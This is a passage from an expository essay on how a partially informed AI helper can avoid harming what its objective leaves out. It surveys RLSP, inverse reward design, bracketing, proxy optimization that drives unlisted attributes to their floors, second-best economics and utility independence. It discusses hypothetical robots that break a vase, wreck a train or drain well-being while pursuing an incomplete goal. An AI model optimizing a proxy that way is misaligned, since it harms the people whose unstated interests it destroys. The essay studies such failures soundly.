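The method adjusts θ step by step to make s₀ as probable as possible, with a prior that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The robot then plans with θ_Alice + λθ_task, which combines these inferred weights with the weights for its assigned task, where λ determines how much the task counts.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods. In the first, the robot followed only its assigned task. In the second, it was penalized for any change in the features, and in the third, for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table shows the results when RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

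| Test room | Task only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the shortest path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train moving round a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, with no task given | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
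| A vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train room, the robot penalised for change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple room, RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more, so the robot kept picking them. In the battery room, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries, because the two explanations fit the evidence almost equally well. The robot still kept the train running. The two penalty methods discouraged this because it used up a battery.

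RLSP failed in the last room because Alice would never have gone near the vase. The vase would have been unbroken whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about its value and the robot walked over it. Similarly, if the newspapers were in an attic the owner never visits, finding them there would not change the odds, and the robot would throw them out. When Shah and colleagues gave RLSP less information, by having it treat all of Alice's possible starting points as equally likely, the robot avoided the distant vase, because Alice could have broken it in some of the histories RLSP then considered. A successor algorithm in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) behaved the same way in these rooms, again failing only with the distant vase.

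The method also depends on an assumption about how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, the algorithm learns little. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid, but it may infer that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't much want apples.

A bigger difficulty is that people value some things they did not arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which exists in spite of human activity, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a possibly important one for more capable systems. RLSP also needs hand-written features and a correct model of how the world works, and the experimenters supplied both.

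### Planning for the worst

Risk aversion can make a robot careful even when it has no evidence that the present state is good. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combines risk aversion with a method for working out which parts of a stated objective the robot can trust.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. She tests it where there is no lava, and does not think to include lava in the reward function. A robot that takes the reward function literally may later encounter lava and drive straight into it. The robot should instead treat the reward function as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind.

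Let w be the weights she really cares about, and let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that her stated reward produces in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good she is at writing rewards, and Z(w) accounts for the other rewards she might have written. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because each possible reward requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample of rewards or replace it with a similar quantity calculated over possible routes.

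The training environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava does not affect φ̃ or Z(w). The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, although it has learned a good deal about dirt and grass. This is useful for selective helpfulness because it separates the attributes the engineer's instructions cover from those they do not.

The inference alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that maximised expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had "worked so hard to achieve". They therefore sample possible weights and have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst of them.

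A worst-case planner has to measure gains and losses from some reference point, and a poor choice can reverse the result. In the study, suppose we set the value of throwing out the newspapers to 0 under both hypotheses. Leaving them is then worth −4 if the owner wants them gone and +2 if she collects them. The worst case is −4 for leaving them and 0 for throwing them out, so the cautious robot throws them out. If the reference point is the starting state, the robot stays put when it is very unsure. But in the paper's tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

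The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered a lava square. When its sensors identified each terrain directly, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, and the engineer had fitted her reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The robot still avoided lava about as well. It did much worse when the engineer based her reward on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. It then had more trouble finding weights on the raw numbers that matched the behaviour her reward produced, and it also had to work out how uncertain to be about those weights.

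A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In their study, a worst-case planner would keep the newspapers if there were a 1% chance that the owner collected them, even though throwing them out would have an expected utility of 3.94. The researchers suggest using the inferred uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

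A less extreme approach is to preserve the person's options. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the less confident a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favour actions that keep or expand her ability to shape her own future. The robot could move the newspapers to a shed, which clears the floor and lets the owner decide about them later. This approach is close to what Russell means by empowering actions, though it assumes that more options are usually good for people.

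### Setting the unknown aside

Some recent work in ethics recommends deciding by the effects one can evaluate and ignoring the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, consider a donor choosing between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets look far better, but saving lives could affect population growth, and through it economic development, natural resources and political stability, for a very long time. If these distant effects matter most and the donor cannot evaluate them, she seems clueless about which gift is better.

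In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, the donor has no more reason to expect harm than benefit, so the unknown effects cancel, like the newspapers at even odds. Greaves thinks these cases are unproblematic. In a complex case, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

Kollin and colleagues represent this second kind of doubt with a range of probabilities. In their example, the nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The probability that they run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish and between 0.3 and 0.8 if she pays for the nets. The expected value is therefore 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. If the donor uses bracketing, she sets future people aside, compares 10 with 1 and chooses the nets.

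In the "bottom-up" version, the donor sets aside each person for whom she can't tell which option is better. This can lead her to choose an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose one person would lose 1 from a change, while one of two others would gain 20 and the other would lose 10, but nobody knows which. The donor would set those two aside and reject the change, although together they are certain to gain 10. Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear and so counts the two together. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) returns to the bottom-up version.

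Kollin and colleagues allow bracketing over dimensions other than people, so we can apply it to the newspapers in the study. If the robot can only place the probability that the owner collects newspapers between 0.3 and 0.8, the expected utility of throwing them out ranges from 2.2 down to −0.8. Bracketing removes the newspapers from the decision, so the robot throws them out to gain the floor space. A helper can therefore disturb something it has set aside in its reasoning, and one that only bracketed could do as much damage as the box-moving robot that gives the vase no weight.

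The main objection to bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example in which A beats B and B beats C because only the first person's interests are clear, but C beats A because the second person clearly gains more than the first loses. Someone with such a ranking might make a series of trades that leaves her with something strictly worse than she started with. They reply that she should first rule out plans that are clearly worse when she counts everyone, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest.

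This prevents the losing trades, but they acknowledge that their method may not recommend gathering information even when that seems necessary. This is a serious weakness for a helper, since Russell's argument depends on the robot having a reason to ask.

### Preferences that people have only in part

Asking helps most if people know what they want. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects that assistance games assume a person already knows her true reward function. He thinks people have clear preferences only within simplified, partial models of the world, which work best in ordinary situations. A complete set of preferences would have to be put together from these partial preferences.

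Armstrong imagines an AI asking someone what she really wants. She says money, and confirms this when asked if she is sure. If the AI assumes that she knows her own preferences, it has no more questions and starts maximising her money. If it thinks she was answering from a partial model, it asks about cases where money is separated from the things that usually come with it. For example, it might ask how she would feel about being rich if she could buy nothing and everyone despised her.

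The off-switch result depends on people saying yes to a plan only when it is good for them. The owner of the study might agree to throw out the newspapers because she is thinking about clutter, and only later remember that she wanted to keep some of the articles. If the robot takes her answer as final, it is no longer uncertain and has no reason to ask again.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could in principle specify their preferences, and are uncertain about them only because they lack the time. On that assumption, a patient robot could eventually get the right answer. Armstrong objects that even then, the answer may depend on how the person combines her partial preferences. Benavoli and colleagues show that incomplete preferences can also weaken the robot's deference. Someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare may choose differently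 on different occasions. She then appears irrational to the robot, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They propose letting people leave such options unranked.

Armstrong accepts that the assumption is harmless in many circumstances and leads to disaster only when an AI takes it to extremes. His view also suggests another reason for an agent to leave most things as they are. If a person's preferences are reliable only in familiar situations, an agent that changes little is more likely to keep her in situations where what it has learned about her still applies.

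## The view that partial help takes from whatever is left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an agent that improves a proxy objective, given to it by its designer, as far as the world allows. The agent has no list of permissions and no uncertainty about its goal. They ask how this optimization affects the designer's overall utility.

### How an incomplete goal drains the rest

In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. Her utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of a common resource. Each attribute also has a floor it cannot go below.

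The human can change the world only through a robot. She gives it a proxy utility function that covers only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The model assumes little about how the robot works, except that it moves the world through possible states and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some state s*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the proxy, so the robot would not have stopped at s*.

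Their example is the recommendation system whose designers care about the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. Suppose the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), every floor is zero, and the proxy covers only the first two attributes.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Overall utility |
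|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Maximise the first two | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximise the first two, keep the others at 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The designers' preferences here are additive (decision theorists call this additive independence), so the system values revenue and engagement quality accurately. The fall from 18 to 14.1 comes entirely from coupling through effects.

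The damage comes late. Suppose the system raises revenue and engagement quality together and, when it needs more of the resource, takes equally from diversity and well-being. It first uses spare capacity, which brings utility to 19.5. Utility keeps rising as the system takes from diversity and well-being, until all four attributes are at 5. Utility then falls, and is back at 18 when revenue and engagement quality reach about 6.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern of early gain, plateau and rapid fall for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen. Designers who looked only at the early results would think the system was working well.

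The turning point depends on sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for how much utility the human gets from a little more of the resource spent on an attribute. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises the human's utility. When both are at 5, the sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, the system keeps moving resources to revenue even though they would add more utility if spent on diversity.

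A second theorem gives the condition under which losses have no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a bounded set. Loosely, the result of changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor, utility will eventually fall below any given level. This happens whichever attributes the human puts in the proxy and however the robot pursues it.

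The condition fails if trades never get worse. Suppose there are only two attributes, the robot can always exchange one unit of the first for one unit of the second, and the human values them equally. The robot could then keep exchanging them forever without changing their total value to her. Usually, though, the more someone has of one thing, the less she gains from another unit, or the more of other things must be given up to provide it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that these diminishing returns, with a few technical assumptions, are enough for the condition to hold.

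### How far the pessimism extends

The result depends on where the world starts. If the recommendation system had started at 1 on every attribute, for a total utility of 4, maximising only the first two would still have raised utility to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that their system starts with high diversity and well-being, so there is a lot to lose. People who are already well served therefore risk losing more from a partial helper than people who are badly served.

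The outcome also depends on how low diversity and well-being can fall. If some rule kept each from falling below 2.5, the system would finish at 18.2, slightly better than it started. The designers could set such a floor without knowing exactly how much diversity is worth, as long as they reserved enough of it.

The assumption that every attribute uses the common resource is strong. A house-sitter, for example, gets no more water for the plants by disturbing the bookshelves. When lowering an attribute frees nothing the agent can use, the proof of the first theorem doesn't apply. The agent might still knock the books over by accident, like the robot with the vase, but it has no reason to keep disturbing the shelves.

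Finally, the robot in the model keeps optimizing indefinitely, whereas the friend at the dinner stops once he has bought a bottle. He can still overspend, but he won't keep improving the wine until the host has no food or savings left. The theorems are most worrying for open-ended goals such as revenue, where an agent can always do a little better.

### Holding things still and changing the goal

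Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that partial help works if the robot keeps every missing attribute at its starting value, much as under the rule of permission. The proxy the human gives the robot is her own utility function with the missing attributes set to those values, so any gain the robot makes on the proxy is an equal gain for her. In the example, this gives 19.5.

This proof does not require additive preferences, but the proxy must be correct at the levels where the other attributes are held. A ranking of wines learned at a fish dinner would fail at a meat dinner. Keeping the unknown attributes fixed therefore prevents any effects on them, but the agent will serve the person's preferences only if its ranking suits the current state.

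This robot also gives up some possible benefits. The best state, worth 20, requires diversity and well-being to fall from 6 to 5, which the robot may not allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that attributes nobody has listed remain a problem.

The other remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the human can react. She can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately.

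Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the missing attributes only what it needs to improve the proxy. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small enough improvement in the proxy also improves the human's utility. The human can let the robot run briefly, work out the sensitivities again, and repeat. In the example, she should start with revenue and engagement quality, and she stops the robot when all four attributes reach 5.

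This procedure can get stuck. Suppose she can include only two attributes and the world is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), worth 19.2. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so there is no strict top two and the guarantee no longer applies. For such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies. The human gives the robot the most and least sensitive attributes and has it hold the others fixed. Here the robot first balances a 4 against the 7.2, which brings both to 5.8 and the total to 19.7. Next it balances another 4 against one of the 5.8s, which brings the total to 19.8. Finally, it balances the remaining 4 and 5.8, which brings the total to 20. They prove that this method always converges to the best possible state.

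For this to work, the human must know the sensitivity of every attribute at each step, including those she could not put into the objective. If she left well-being out because she can't measure it, she may not notice when it has become the attribute that matters most. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for her to respond, and must not interfere with her ability to change its goal.

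### The theory of second best

Economists had already found that improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. In an ideal competitive market, the price of each good equals the cost of making one more unit. A distortion is anything that makes the price differ from that cost, such as a tax or a monopoly. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that removing one distortion can make people worse off when another has to stay.

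Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises an example from the original article. A small country produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. There is a tariff on Z that nobody can remove. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on Y is above zero but below the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the tariff on Z. If they use Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y. So a government that knows only that tariffs are distortions cannot tell what to do about the tariff on Y.

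The best tariff in this example depends on how the goods go together in people's preferences, but the difficulty remains when preferences are additive. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, considers three goods that cost the same to produce and share a total of 100 units of resources. People's utility is a sum of three terms, one for each good, with diminishing returns. Lipsey finds that if Y has a fixed tax of 100%, removing a tax on Z of up to 61% lowers welfare.

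The table gives the amounts when the utility of each good is the cube root of its quantity. The tax revenue stays in the economy, so a tax does harm only by changing what people buy.

| Tax on Z | X | Y | Z | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 54.3 | 19.2 | 26.6 | 9.45 |
| 26% | 48.6 | 17.2 | 34.3 | 9.48 |
| None | 42.5 | 15.0 | 42.5 | 9.45 |

With no taxes, people would buy 33.3 of each good. The tax on Y makes them buy too little of it. When the government removes the tax on Z, people buy more Z, and some of the resources for it come from Y, which was already too scarce. If the tax on Z starts at 26%, removing it makes the amounts of X and Z equal, as they should be, but this gain is smaller than the loss from the further drop in Y.

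The remedy for the recommendation system also works here. Suppose the government removes the 61% tax on Z but uses a quota to keep Y at 19.2. People divide the remaining resources equally between X and Z, 40.4 each, and utility rises to 9.54, which is higher than any tax on Z could achieve without the quota. Removing the tax without the quota was harmful only because it changed the amount of Y.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it beyond markets to other subjects, including the choice of abstract moral and political principles. The mathematics applies to any function that someone wants to maximise when one of the conditions for the maximum cannot be met. A helper who knows the ideal wine for an ideal dinner is in this position if the food will not be ideal.

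### When fixing one thing at a time is safe

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston (1965) pointed out that the difficulty disappears if the economy is separable. An economy is separable if, for example, one part has no direct effects on the rest, and the goods in that part neither complement nor substitute for the goods in the rest. The ordinary rules then remain correct in that part whatever is wrong elsewhere. Lipsey accepts this but says he knows of few, if any, cases in which anyone has shown that real markets are separable.

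The condition is also stricter than it looks. Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* describes a case in which utility is the product of the cube roots of three goods. Two of them, Y and Z, come from the same limited resources, though they might seem unrelated because someone with a given income spends the same amount on Z whatever Y costs. With a fixed 10% tax on Y, the best tax on Z is 4.8%, and removing a tax on Z does harm if that tax is below 9.8%.

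Robin Boadway and Richard Harris (1977) investigated when piecemeal policy is justified, as did Blackorby, Davidson and Schworm (1991) in *The validity of piecemeal second-best policy*. Boadway later concluded, in a passage Lipsey quotes, that simple piecemeal rules fail except under "extremely unlikely combinations of taste and technology".

Another economist, Arnold Harberger, was more hopeful. He argued in 1971 that judging a small policy change requires considering only the activities that are both distorted and affected by it, and he thought there would usually be few. Lipsey replies that nearly all activities are distorted, and that nobody has shown that a typical policy affects only a few. This is a factual disagreement about how far a change's effects spread, which could differ between a national tax and an errand. For example, a helper who buys a bottle of wine on a fixed budget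 affects very little else at the dinner.

In one well-known case, the simple rule survives in a very imperfect world. *Separability and public finance* (Gauthier and Laroque, 2009) starts from a theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. A government wants to redistribute income but can observe only what people earn, not their abilities. If it taxes high earners too heavily, they will work less and pass for people of lower ability. Taxing some goods more than others might therefore seem useful.

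The government can change what people consume without affecting their reasons to work if it keeps each person's V the same and each person's utility has the form U(V(c), ℓ, n). Here c is the goods she consumes, ℓ is how much she works, and n is her ability. V ranks bundles of goods, and this ranking must be the same for everyone, however much they work. The government should then provide those levels of V as cheaply as possible, which means leaving the choice of goods alone and redistributing only through the income tax.

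The result can fail if either part of the separation fails. If more able people have different tastes, the government can use taxes on goods to tell people apart. If what people buy changes wages, their purchases affect the problem the government was trying to keep separate. Gauthier and Laroque show that the result can still hold when tastes differ, provided the government can observe the reason, such as family size, and adjust the income tax for it.

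Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive separability*, give a more general condition. Decisions are separable if changing them in ways that leave people equally well off would not alter anyone's reasons to behave honestly in the rest of the scheme. Under some technical conditions, the best policy is then to let people make these decisions freely, given suitable prices and budgets. Budgets matter for a helper too. If the host gives the friend a separate sum for the wine, the friend can choose freely without spending the fish money, but somebody who can judge the whole evening still has to decide how large that sum should be.

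### Does ignorance favour the simple rule?

A policymaker rarely knows enough to work out the second-best tax. In *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best* (1977), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that she should follow the ordinary first-best rule when she can't tell even whether the second-best tax is higher or lower than the first-best one. He calls this informational poverty. He also assumes that losses grow faster the further a tax moves from its best value.

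Suppose distortions elsewhere make the best policy for Z either a 5% tax or a 5% subsidy, with equal probability, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best value. With no tax or subsidy, the loss is 25 in either case. With a 1% tax, it is 16 or 36, which averages 26. A 1% subsidy has the same average loss. On average, the policymaker does best with no tax or subsidy, even though she knows that zero is not the ideal.

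Lipsey agrees with the calculation but denies that it supports the first-best rule. Ng's policymaker starts from a market where that rule already holds, while real policymakers usually inherit a distortion. Suppose the tax on Z is already 10%, and a policymaker does not know whether it should be higher or lower. If the best tax is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, then by the same calculation she does best to leave it at 10%. Lipsey concludes that Ng's argument supports the status quo, whatever it is.

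With losses of this kind, it is possible to say exactly where the two positions differ. If t is the tax and m is the unknown best tax, then

expected loss = (t − average of m)² + variance of m

The policymaker can't do anything about the variance, so she should set t to her average estimate of the best tax. Ng is right if that average is zero, and Lipsey is right if it equals the present tax. Her ignorance alone doesn't determine which of them is right. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct, but they still disagree about whether Ng's rule applies when the first-best rule is not already in force.

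Ng gives the example of a polluter that pays less in tax than the damage it causes. He would raise the tax to the full amount of the damage, even if he knew nothing about how this would interact with distortions elsewhere. In his reply, *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey agrees that governments should tax heavy polluters. But he rejects the general rule, because the effect of a large change depends on the shape of the welfare curve between the old tax and the new one, which a badly informed policymaker doesn't know.

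Which starting point is better for a helper depends on how the current situation came about. When people have arranged a room to suit themselves, Lipsey's advice is safer. Nobody chooses pollution for its own sake, so there is less reason to treat the current amount as a good guess at the right one.

Lipsey also questions the assumption that losses keep growing faster. If they did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. But people would stop buying peanuts, and the loss would level off. Where it is levelling off, a small change in a random direction helps on average. This objection is correct but may not matter much. In Lipsey's example with the 10% tax on Y, the levelling off begins only when the tax on Z reaches about 106%, which he concedes has little practical relevance.

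He recommends pursuing narrower aims with knowledge of the particular case, such as cutting emissions by a fixed amount at the lowest cost. He admits that this may have side effects elsewhere, and leaves it to judgement how many of them to consider. Delegating a small, well-defined job to an agent is similar, because the person who defines the job has to decide which side effects the agent can safely ignore.

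### When effort is the scarce resource

The shared resource may also be the helper's own effort. In "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. For example, a school may want a teacher to raise pupils' test scores and also encourage their curiosity. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, the teacher might spend less effort on curiosity.

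The answer depends on the cost of effort to the teacher, C(e₁, e₂), where e₁ is effort on test scores and e₂ is effort on curiosity. The bonus draws effort away from curiosity if

∂²C/∂e₁∂e₂ > 0

A positive cross-derivative means that more effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder, as when both take up the same hours. If the cross-derivative is zero, the bonus doesn't change effort on curiosity. If it is negative, because one task makes the other easier, the bonus increases effort on both.

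For example, let the cost be ½e₁² + ½e₂² + k e₁e₂, where k is the cross-derivative. Suppose the teacher's enjoyment of encouraging curiosity is worth 1 to her per unit of effort, and the school raises the bonus from 1 to 1.5 per unit of effort on test scores.

| k | Effort on curiosity before | Effort on curiosity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.33 |

In one of Holmström and Milgrom's cases, the worker cares only about total effort and is willing to do some work without a bonus. If the employer then offers any bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all their effort into it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

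A fixed wage works because people will do some of a job for its own sake. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model optimizes only its proxy, so it would not start promoting well-being if the human removed revenue from the objective. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a bonus for the first kind can't draw effort from the second. This would protect well-being on the recommendation site only if the designers also divided the screen, since otherwise the two systems would compete for the same space.

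## When one aspect can be decided without knowing the others

A friend who doesn't change the food can still bring the wrong wine. Suppose the host assigns the following utilities to the four possible dinners.

| | Fish | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| White wine | 10 | 3 |
| Red wine | 6 | 9 |

White is better than red by 4 if the dish is fish, and worse by 6 if it is meat.

To choose correctly, the friend has to know what the dish is, but not how much the host likes it. If both fish dinners were worth 100 more, white would still be better with fish and red with meat. If he can't find out what the dish is, he can use the probability p that it is fish. White is then worth 3 + 7p on average and red is worth 9 − 3p, so he should buy white if p is above 0.6. An extra 100 for both fish dinners would add 100p to each average, so his choice would stay the same. He can therefore know little about the food,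 as long as he knows how it affects the comparison between wines.

Whether he could ignore the food altogether depends on whether his choice involves risk, and on what kind of risk.

### Preferential independence

Let x₁ and x₂ be any two wines, and y₁ and y₂ any two dishes. The wine is preferentially independent of the food if

(x₁, y₁) ≿ (x₂, y₁) if and only if (x₁, y₂) ≿ (x₂, y₂)

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". In other words, the ranking of wines is the same whatever the dish. The host's preferences fail this test, because white beats red in one column and loses in the other.

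The condition can hold in only one direction. In the soup example from Boutilier and colleagues, the diner wants a different wine with each soup but prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whichever wine is served. The soup is therefore preferentially independent of the wine, but the wine is not preferentially independent of the soup. Someone ordering for this diner could choose the soup without knowing the wine, but would need to know the soup before choosing the wine.

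Economists call the same condition separability. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives an example where it fails. A commuter who would rather drive to work than cycle prefers a car to a bicycle if she also has ten gallons of gasoline. If she has no gasoline, she prefers the bicycle.

Bergstrom proves that x is separable from y exactly when utility has the form

u(x, y) = U(v(x), y)

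where U increases with v(x). Here v is a score for the wine alone, and a higher score is better with every dish. A selective helper can raise this score without knowing y. This is also why a separate budget can work. If a person's preferences about clothes are separable from everything else, she can spend a given clothes budget well without considering her other purchases.

If a helper is responsible for several things, those things have to be separable from everything else as a group. Suppose the friend buys both wine and flowers, and the host's utility is wg + f, where w is the quality of the wine, f is the quality of the flowers and g is the number of guests who drink. Better wine and better flowers are always improvements, so each is preferentially independent of the rest. But a point of wine quality is worth four points of flower quality with four drinkers, and only one point with one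 drinker. The friend can therefore choose between two bottles at the same price without knowing g, but he needs to know g to divide a fixed sum between wine and flowers.

### Utility independence

Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. Suppose a shop has two bottles of wine at the same price. One has a quality of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other has lost its label, and its quality is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With a simple dish, a wine of quality q is worth √q, so even a modest wine gives most of the benefit. With a grand dish, it is worth q², so only a very good wine adds much.

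| | Bottle of quality 0.4 | Unlabelled bottle, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dish | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Grand dish | 0.16 | 0.5 |

Better wine is better with either dish, so the wine is preferentially independent of the food. But the friend should buy the reliable bottle if the dish is simple and gamble on the other bottle if the dish is grand. He can't choose between them just by knowing that better wine is better, because the choice also depends on the dish.

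Utility independence would let him choose. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines x as utility independent of y if the ranking of lotteries over x does not depend on the level at which y is fixed. A lottery is any set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Keeney points out that a sure outcome is a lottery without uncertainty, so utility independence implies preferential independence. The example of the two bottles shows that preferential independence does not imply utility independence.

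Utility independence gives the utility function a definite form. As Bacchus and Grove (2013) explain in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, x is utility independent of y exactly when utility can take the form

u(x, y) = f(y) + g(y)v(x), with g(y) always positive.

This is because two utility functions rank all lotteries the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For the dinner, v(x) is the value of the wine alone, f(y) is what the food contributes regardless of the wine, and g(y) is how much the wine matters with that food. The food may make the wine more or less important, but it can't change which gamble on wine is best.

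Utility independence can also hold in only one direction. Suppose x and y are the qualities of the wine and the food, from 0 to 1, and utility is y + (1 + y²)x. This has the required form, so the friend can choose between risky bottles without knowing about the food. The cook, however, may need to know about the wine to choose a recipe. Suppose one recipe is certain to reach a quality of 0.55, and another is equally likely to reach 0 or 1. If the wine has a quality of 0, the safe recipe is better, with an expected utility of 0.55 against 0.5. If the wine has a quality of 1, the risky recipe is better, with an expected utility of 2 against about 1.85.

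When two attributes are utility independent of each other, utility has the form

u(x, y) = a v(x) + b w(y) + k v(x)w(y)

Here v and w run from 0 to 1, and the constants a, b and k add up to 1. Utility is a sum if k is zero, and otherwise it can be rewritten as a product of one term for each attribute, plus a constant. With more attributes, according to Bacchus and Grove, utility still takes one of these two forms if every group of attributes is utility independent of all the others. If this is true only of single attributes, the form is multilinear, meaning that there may be a separate constant for every combination of attributes, so ten attributes can require as many as 1,023 constants.

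The simpler forms don't require checking every group. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gives conditions that require only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption concerns either the trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over one, and he thinks people can reasonably judge such assumptions.

### Additive independence

Even with utility independence, the friend can't ignore every feature of the food. Suppose utility is 0.7x + 0.7y − 0.4xy, where x is 1 if the wine arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the same for the food. A dinner with both is worth 1, with only one 0.7, and with neither 0, so each can partly make up for the absence of the other.

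The host has ordered the food from a shop that shares a delivery van with a shop across town. Each evening, the van delivers for only one of the shops, and each is equally likely. If the friend orders the wine from the host's shop, both things arrive or neither does, which is worth 0.5 on average. If he orders from the other shop, exactly one of them arrives, which is worth 0.7. The other shop is the better choice, even though the wine and the food each have an even chance of arriving wherever he orders, and he does nothing to the food.

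In an example from Bacchus and Grove, the preference goes the other way. A person's utility is 5 if she is healthy and wealthy, 2 if she is only healthy, 1 if she is only wealthy and 0 if she is neither. An even chance of having both or neither is worth 2.5 to her, while an even chance of having only health or only wealth is worth 1.5. If the host felt this way about food and wine, the friend should use the host's shop. To choose a shop, the friend has to know both how much the host wants wine and whether wine is worth more to the host with food or without it.

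Two attributes are additively independent if this never matters. Formally, the person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same odds for x and the same odds for y, however the two vary together. Bacchus and Grove state the equivalent form, which is a sum:

u(x, y) = v(x) + f(y)

Unlike the other conditions, additive independence always holds in both directions. It is also the strongest, since a sum is the special case of f(y) + g(y)v(x) in which g is constant. It therefore implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence.

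An interaction that is harmless over a narrow range can also reverse a preference over a wider one. In the van example, the value of having wine is 0.7 − 0.4y, which is positive for all values of y from 0 to 1. If the food could score more than 1.75 on the same scale, having wine would make the evening worse. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that, for the sums, products and related forms it covers, a utility with no upper or lower limit must either be a sum or reverse preferences about some attributes. A helper who has learned that the preference for wine doesn't depend on the food at ordinary dinners should not assume that this holds at very unusual ones.

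### What each kind of act requires

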